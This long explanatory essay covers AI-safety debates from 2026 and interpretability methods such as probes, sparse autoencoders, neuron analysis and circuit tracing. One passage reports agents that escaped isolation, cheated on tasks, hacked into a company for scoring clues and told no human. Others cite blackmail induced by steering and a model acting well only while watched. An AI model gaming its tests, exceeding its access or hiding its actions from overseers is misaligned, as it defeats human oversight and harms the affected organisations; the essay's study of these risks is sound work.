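In September 2026, the argument reached a much wider public when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He ended by asking researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence by reinforcement learning without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

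Coxon asks what people should understand before the training run begins, which is an earlier deadline than the one for Amodei's scan. A scan checks a model that already exists, and developers can decline to release one that fails. The earlier deadline matters if a system could become dangerous during training, and the escapes from test environments suggest that this is possible even for much weaker systems.

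Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considers the companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. Hubinger publicly agreed with him, writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Coxon's resignation is evidence of his judgement more than of the models. Hubinger's reply is better evidence, since he leads the work that would have to produce such a plan.

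Cameron Berg took up Coxon's question that month in a Wall Street Journal article. Berg founded Reciprocal Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems might be conscious, and his earlier essay *Nobody Ever Checked* (2026) covered the same subject. According to a summary by the French site Contrepoints, Berg argued that the closest thing to a leading AI model is a brain, because both are networks that learn representations and act on them. He concluded that a network trained on the products of human minds develops an artificial psychology, whether or not anyone intended it.

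Berg's main example is the Hugging Face incident. In his telling, 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation discovered a shared file system and used it as a discussion forum. One found a way to pass every task by cheating. After reading the scientific paper behind the test, the agents became convinced that a human grader would punish cheats, and they began to call those who had cheated "contaminated". The belief was false, but it led a class of agents to act as if they had nothing left to lose. Eventually, 700 agents hacked into a large AI company to look for clues about the scoring. Many wrote that their actions were unethical, but none of them told a human.

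Berg's case for studying AI systems doesn't depend on whether software can believe or fear anything. Many readers will say it cannot, and Berg thinks they misunderstand what these systems are. But if an internal state that works like a belief about punishment leads agents to break into a company, people have reason to measure it whether or not the agents feel anything. Berg also cites an experiment in which researchers strengthened a pattern of activations linked to desperation, which made a model more likely to blackmail someone.

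The comparison with brains is less convincing than the example. Two learning networks can work very differently, and after more than a century of studying brains, neuroscientists still cannot reliably read someone's intentions. Berg wants instruments that measure what happens inside models and show how states resembling emotions affect behaviour, and he wants AI companies and publicly funded researchers to treat this work as a safety priority. He does not want to give up AI, which he estimates has made research in his laboratory five times faster.

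### Soares on regulators and the first critical use

Amodei and Berg mainly want tools for examining models. Soares (2023) asks for much more in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He wants a theory of cognition good enough to predict what a system will do in circumstances where nobody has observed it. Without one, he considers the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI "quite dim".

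Soares holds this view partly because he is pessimistic about the aims that training produces. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they came to want tasty food rather than whatever food best served that purpose, with odd details such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. He likewise expects an AI system to care about things that merely correlated with reward during training. Critics reply that evolution only set up how brains learn. They argue that a person comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, which is closer to how developers train AI and makes the outcome look less alarming. The rest of Soares's case depends only on the weaker claim that training might go wrong and that nobody could easily tell.

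Soares then asks readers to imagine that the world has halted the development of more capable AI, and that regulators must decide who may continue. One company points out how rarely its model says offensive things. Another has tests showing that its model can't yet deceive people. A third proposes to have AI systems solve alignment, and a fourth has arranged incentives so that if one AI turns on people, another will report it. Soares expects regulators to fail because they have no accepted theory for judging these plans. The companies have money and status, and officials who can't say what is missing will find it hard to keep refusing everyone.

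Soares contrasts this with a world in which several teams deeply understand existing models and can prove it. They could hand-write small programs that do parts of what trained models do, and predict strange failures before anyone observed them. The teams would have competing theories of how more powerful systems would think. Regulators could then listen to the scientists, as they do in other fields, and license only teams that could explain their systems in detail and say why the next step would not be catastrophic. Even then, Soares is not thrilled about relying on a bureaucracy, but he thinks a civilisation could perhaps survive it.

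Amodei's reason for not requiring scans supports part of this, since he also found the science too immature for a law to specify what companies should do. He concluded that governments should ask for openness in the meantime, while Soares sees the immaturity as a reason not to let companies continue.

Even a good theory would have to work the first time a system could actually seize power. Suppose a country is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator. It could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaved. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

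With a theory of cognition, researchers could try to read a system's internal states, work out what state it would be in if it believed it had real power, and create that state in a simulation. But they would have to rely on the same theory to judge whether the simulated state matched the real one. If the theory were wrong on that point, the experiment would not reveal the error.

Soares compares this with Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for two centuries but fails at very high speeds. At 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula understates an object's kinetic energy by less than 0.01%. At half the speed of light the error is 19%, and at nine-tenths it is 69%. Before Einstein, the only signs of the problem were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A theory of AI cognition might likewise fit every laboratory result and still fail once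 a system had options that could not be reproduced in a laboratory.

Soares concludes from the comparison that the first critical use of AI should be the most modest one that would do the job, just as Newton's mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit. His argument is weaker if AI gains power gradually, because people could then check a theory against many small, survivable increases in power before relying on it for a large one. Soares expects a sharp difference between the laboratory and the world, and nobody yet knows whether he is right.

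In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to alchemy. Alchemists had recipes, and some of their reactions worked, but they didn't know enough chemistry to understand why no amount of heating and mixing would turn lead into gold. Similarly, a modern developer can follow a recipe to produce a capable model without being able to predict its goals.

The comparison to alchemy fits some parts of the field better than others. AI researchers have curves that predict a model's loss and a tested account of how small models do addition, while alchemists had nothing similar. The comparison fits best on the point that matters most to the argument for urgency, since no one has a theory that predicts what goals a given kind of training will produce.

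### Speed up, slow down or stop

People who accept most of these premises recommend very different things. Horvitz, West and Berg want faster research into how AI works, as Amodei did in 2025. Coxon wants companies to coordinate, and he suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

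Some politicians would go further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules. One reason Sanders gave was that the leaders of AI companies admit they do not fully understand the technology.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can slow AI down. In 2025 Amodei thought this was almost impossible, which left speeding up the science as the main option, but he has since become more open to slowing down. Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους* lists him and Pachocki among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that the world may need the option of buying time. Coxon is fairly hopeful about the American companies. He wrote in a thread, quoted at length in Turkish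 in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between them more feasible, though he did not think the world was on course to prevent a global race. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause.

Soares would rather stop AI development than pause it for alignment research. He doubts that a pause would be enough, partly because he expects the research to make AI more capable before it makes AI safe. He would rather humanity look for another route to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers, which he also considers dangerous but more manageable. His fallback is to "make AI a science again", provided that something keeps the new science from causing a catastrophe before people learn to build AI that cares about good things.

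## How do researchers find out what a model represents?

To check a model's aims by looking inside it, as Amodei wants to do, researchers first have to know what its activations represent. They usually assume that each feature, the pattern of activations for one concept, is a direction. If a layer has 4,000 activations, its state is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, and moving the point in a particular direction makes the layer represent a particular concept, such as French or anger, more strongly.

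The assumption is only partly right. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes models in which days of the week and months of the year lie on loops, and years of history lie on a smooth curve. The helix that small models use for numbers is similar. But many concepts do behave roughly like directions, and most of the field's tools rely on this.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a sentence is about cats. They collect 2,000 sentences, half of them about cats, run each one through the model, and save the activations x from one layer. Training then looks for a list of numbers w and a constant b that make

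p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

close to 1 for the cat sentences and close to 0 for the rest. Here w·x means multiplying each activation by its own number in w and adding up the results. The model's weights stay as they were. Finally, the researchers try the probe on sentences that it has not seen.

A cruder method is to average a model's activations on text about a concept and treat that average as a direction. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of an AI with three neurons, whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] on material about cats. A new activation of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] points in almost the same direction as this average (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99), while [0, 0.9, 0.1] is nearly at right angles to it (0.04). In practice, researchers also subtract the average for other text, because otherwise the direction would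 mostly reflect what all text has in common.

The test on new sentences is essential because a probe with 4,000 activations to draw on can almost always separate the 2,000 sentences it was trained on perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A probe that passes the test may still have learned the wrong thing. If most of the cat sentences mention vets or litter trays, for example, the probe may detect pets in general rather than cats.

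Better examples can fix that problem, but they cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The number helix includes a dial that turns once every two units, so a probe could easily tell odd numbers from even ones. It would probably work just as well while the model was comparing 36 and 59 to find the larger, even though that task doesn't depend on whether a number is odd or even. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the activations, which is all a probe can support by itself, to an explanation of the network's computation.

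Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. To discover others, researchers first tried examining neurons one at a time.

### Neurons with several meanings

To study a neuron, researchers run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate it most. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, this worked well in the early layers, where many neurons clearly detected curves. It often failed deeper in the network. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes the best-known example, a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

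The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A network with 1,000 neurons and one feature per neuron could represent only 1,000 features, which is far too few for ordinary text. Anthropic researchers developed the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread.

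Two neurons can represent five features. If the neurons' activations are the axes of a plane, the features can be five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is how far the neurons' current state extends along its arrow, and it measures how strongly the feature is present. When only feature 1 is active, its reading is 1. Its two neighbours each give a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two each give cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If the network ignores every reading below, say, 0.35, only the correct one remains.

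The scheme breaks down when two features that are not neighbours are active together, as in five of the ten possible pairs. Features 1 and 3, for example, add up to an arrow that points exactly at feature 2. Feature 2 then reads 0.62, while the two active features read only 0.19 each. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that registers "dog" and "heart" at once and may end up with "apple".

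How much that matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when any is active, there is about a 2% chance that at least one other is too. If each is active half the time, the chance is 84%. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rarely active, which is common because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

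The example also shows why single neurons would be hard to interpret. If the first neuron is the horizontal axis and feature 1 lies along it, then feature 1 sets that neuron to 1, features 2 and 5 set it to 0.31, and features 3 and 4 set it to −0.81. The neuron responds to all five features, so it doesn't represent any single one.

Larger networks can represent many more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. But only a limited number of features can be active at once and still be read back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, in theoretical models, a simple linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a number that grows only in proportion to it.

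There is fairly direct evidence of superposition in one part of real language models, the output layer, which represents tens of thousands of tokens in a few thousand dimensions. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined this layer in open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Every token had a representation, the representations overlapped, and the overlap shrank in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as the researchers' theory predicted.

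Unlike in the output layer, though, researchers don't know in advance what the items in the middle of a network are. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that earlier tests of whether superposition causes polysemantic neurons used toy models whose features the experimenters had defined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they can also appear in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

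### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the explanation, researchers need a way to recover the overlapping features. Since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which Wang and colleagues used to find the "toxic persona" feature. This second network works in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first step, the encoder, turns the model's activations x into a much longer list f, with one strength for each candidate feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

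‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Suppose that the state in the five-arrow example is exactly feature 1. An autoencoder could rebuild it perfectly from feature 1 at strength 1, or from features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. The penalty favours the first, correct answer because its total strength is 1 rather than 3.24. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, the penalty wrongly favours feature 2 alone. Even when the autoencoder picks the right feature, it understates the strength, because lowering it slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. With λ at 0.2,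 a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic applied the method to a model with a single layer of 512 neurons and extracted thousands of features, including one that seemed to represent God. In May 2024, Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

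Other features appeared to concern deception, criminal activity and dangerous computer code. The paper, also on the Transformer Circuits Thread, warns against reading too much into these, because a model can know about lies without lying. It needs some representation of deception just to summarise a spy novel.

### Steering

Researchers have only correlational evidence about an autoencoder feature until they intervene on it. In steering, they change the model's activations x while it runs, often by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to get x + αd, and compare the outputs with and without the change. If adding the direction produces a behaviour, the direction can cause it. Researchers can also remove the direction, and if the behaviour then stops, the model was relying on it. They use a random direction of the same length as a control, since any large enough disturbance will change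 what a model writes.

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic ran a public demonstration in which it turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model mentioned the bridge in its replies to most questions. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

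No probe could have shown this. But the research paper set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, which can put a network into a state that ordinary text never produces. The result therefore does not show what the feature does at its usual strength. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of the number helix was stricter, because the values they swapped in stayed close to the model's ordinary activations.

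Steering can also fail to show that a feature is mislabeled. If researchers amplify a feature they have labeled "honesty" and the model starts to write about honesty, they have confirmed that the feature affects what the model writes about. They would have to check separately whether the model had become more honest.

### Problems with sparse autoencoders

By 2025, many researchers had lost confidence in sparse autoencoders, partly because the method gives inconsistent results. That year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. Many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so researchers can't assume that any one run has found the features the model itself uses.

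The reconstructions are also incomplete. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when it replaced GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. If a dangerous tendency were in the missing part, a search through the features would not find it.

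Many features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* notes that a supposed "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

Sparse autoencoders find plausible features even in networks that have learned nothing, which is perhaps the most awkward result for the method. When researchers trained them on transformers with random weights, the usual summary scores, including automated ratings of how interpretable the features were, were often close to those for trained models. One explanation is that the structure was already in the text. The word "cat" produces distinctive activations whatever the weights are, and an autoencoder can pick these out. Another explanation is that a random network creates similar structure by itself.

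Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but researchers can't use average scores to distinguish these from features that don't. Anyone who reports a feature therefore needs to run the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control.

In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts cites a result that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well methods detect concepts and steer models. He also cites a 2026 paper that disputes this. A later section covers how sparse autoencoders have done on safety tasks.

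Researchers had turned to autoencoders because they thought neurons were unreadable, but they had not compared the two very carefully. As late as March 2026, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that earlier work only suggested that autoencoders gave cleaner units, without quantitatively comparing how the two respond to concepts. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had compared them on one point, sparsity, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that explaining a piece of behaviour takes about as few MLP neurons as autoencoder features.

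### Cammarata's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the idea of superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field made a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026, revised 30 October), he proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons have a meaning people can understand and that researchers can study them directly.

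He starts with the cat-and-car neuron. After seeing its images hundreds of times, he spent a few seconds looking for one thing they might have in common, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's face and the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it responds to V-shaped flames too, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. These further cases matter because describing the neuron as a detector of cats and cars gives no reason to expect it to fire for flames or pool tables.

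Cammarata also withdraws his own evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to read back. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, and that as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit with the right structure.

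InceptionV1's last layer did have almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata blames on the network's design. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have each responded to unrelated things instead.

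This is his strongest evidence, because he changed one thing at a time and the hypothesis could have failed. But it comes from image models. A language model has to handle many more rare, specific facts, which is where superposition should be most useful.

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation to explain neurons that still seem to have several meanings. On this account, a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then extends from there in the same way. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Another neuron, in a leading language model, fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned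 out to be "pr" words as well.

This approach is risky because a determined person can find something in common between almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. Their shared origin could explain the neuron's responses, or it could be a coincidence. Researchers can test the explanation by using it to predict how the neuron will respond to something new, such as an Italian bicycle part or a kiwifruit from New Zealand.

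### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's numbers attracted the most attention. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI interpreted about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. In 2026, using modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning.

For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he counted poles instead of neurons. Each neuron has two poles, one for strongly positive activation and one for strongly negative. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

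As thezvi pointed out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Part of the difference comes from using different models, and part from counting poles instead of neurons, since a neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs but counts as two clean poles. The sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons removes both differences, with a sampling error of about four percentage points, but the test had also changed.

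In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each neuron responded to, and a model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. The 2026 test was whether a neuron has one main job, which depends mostly on its strong activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Its main job is clear, but the explanation "the *Titanic*" would predict its weaker activations poorly, so the neuron could pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one.

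How interpretable neurons appear depends heavily on the test. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a 2022 test of whether a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron, which 35% of neurons in ordinary models passed. A year later, the median neuron in Anthropic's single-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on a stricter scale.

Cammarata accepts much of this. He writes that the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. The increase is probably real, since today's tools are far better than GPT-4 was in 2023, but nobody can say how large it is without running the old and new tests on the same neurons.

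### Tests since the essay

The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), appeared on 10 November and studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. To test how many of a neuron's activations matter, the researchers deleted the weakest 92.2% of activations each time the model ran, which raised its loss by 2.9%. They call this a modest effect, and it does suggest that a few strong activations account for most of what neurons contribute. But loss changes slowly with training computation. On the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, training with roughly 40% less computation would also raise loss by 2.9%, so the weak activations still contribute to the model's performance.

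Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents describe neurons in plain language and tested the descriptions in three ways. First, another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is the easiest version of the test because random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could possibly have repaired. Finally, they used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

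These results partly address the worry that explanations of neurons are stories invented afterwards, since an invented story should not help anyone predict a neuron's activations or set a new activation record. They don't show that every neuron has one meaning, and Tigges and colleagues say that some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron usually relates to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

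Support from outside Goodfire came two weeks later. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on work done at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in an open Llama model activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

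They also found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model stopped giving the right fact, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. Their paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

### How other researchers responded

Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI, where an employee who posts as roon thought that people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". OpenAI may also have had a business interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the company had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. One observer quoted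 by thezvi summed up their view, including that of OpenAI's Leo Gao, as "it's... fine".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Yudkowsky replied with a parable and did not accept the conclusions. Thezvi thinks Yudkowsky has become slightly less pessimistic about AI.

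Nanda's more serious objection would apply even if Cammarata's percentages were right. Researchers can understand some of what a neuron does without understanding all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and researchers couldn't tell this from the separate descriptions "pointed objects" and "socks".

Cammarata argues that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. He calls the hope that such mapping will be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". He has also come to think of a neuron less as representing a thing than as a gate, which matters for what it lets through to the rest of the network. On that view, nobody can fully describe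 a neuron without tracing what happens after it fires.

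## How do researchers trace the steps of a model's reasoning?

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know which features or neurons drove which others as the model produced it. Their best-known method is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

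### From a prompt to a graph

The researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace a step of the calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one point in a network. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one, which shortens the chains researchers have to follow. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

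On its own, the substitute is a rough copy. When built for an 18-layer test model, it picked the same next token as the original half the time, on a test that left out tokens the original predicted with very high confidence. For each prompt they study, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns into the substitute and add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever it still gets wrong. These corrections guarantee that the output matches exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

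Holding the attention patterns fixed also makes the arithmetic simple, because each feature's input becomes a plain sum. The link from one feature to another has the strength

A = a × w

where a is how active the first feature is and w is the weight of the connection between them. To take invented numbers, suppose that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5. It then contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and everything else 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4, and half of it comes from "Texas".

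The result is an attribution graph, a map of how features influenced one another on one prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group those that play the same role.

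So far, the graph describes only the substitute. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers set a group of its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength and see what changes. They hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are bound to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which this setup does not guarantee.

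### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have done this in one step, by recalling a similar sentence from training, or in two, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The graph showed both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. Separately, the word "capital" activated features that prepare the model to say the name of a capital. These two groups together activated "say Austin". The shortcut was a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

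Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital" itself, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

The best evidence came from swapping features between prompts. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, turned down the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin would not be expected to change its answer this way. Swaps that put in a place other than a US state needed a stronger adjustment.

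### Rhymes and sums

The researchers also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison.

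When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model built the line towards "habit" instead. They then put features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for instance, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The change worked only at the line break, which suggests that the model makes its plan only there. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute may lack features for some of the words.

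The graph for 36 + 59 shows how the model combines the two paths for addition. On the exact path, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The same feature is active in some academic citations. For example, the journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helps the model predict the final 5 of the year.

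Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact numbers. The experiment still supports the idea that the two paths are largely separate, since the last digit changed while the tens digit stayed the same.

The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where Haiku mistakenly claimed to have carried the one. They found the same features as before, so Haiku had not done the sum a different way.

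### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They write that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. A trained person can usually see the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, but checking it takes longer.

Some of the computation is missing because the substitute is inaccurate. Its average reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7%, but some cases were much worse. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost every node on those words was an error node. Haiku refused the request, but nobody could trace why. Errors also build up. One layer after an intervention, the original and the substitute changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8,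 but they diverged considerably over later layers.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves a different gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, it correctly answered "B". The graph traced this answer to features that marked B as the right option, but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. A later method on the Transformer Circuits Thread adds explanations of attention. These confirmed some earlier guesses, but many questions about attention remain open.

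### Successors in 2026

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders draw these graphs for popular open models, and other groups soon looked for ways to do without the substitute. Arora and colleagues traced circuits directly through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the method on grammar, using sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have" rather than "has". When they kept about 200 neurons working normally and set the rest to their average values, the model chose the right verb form almost as reliably as before. When they set only those 200 or so neurons to their average values, the model nearly lost the ability to choose the right form.

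They also repeated the Dallas experiment. Llama had small groups of neurons that connected a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Because the model came from a different company and the method used no transcoder, the two-step route is unlikely to be a product of Anthropic's tools. *ADAG* (2026) automated the slowest part of the work. It sorts the parts of a graph into groups and has a language model describe what each group responds to and what it promotes. The test again used state capitals, now the field's standard example, so it is less clear how well these methods work on reasoning that nobody has already figured out.

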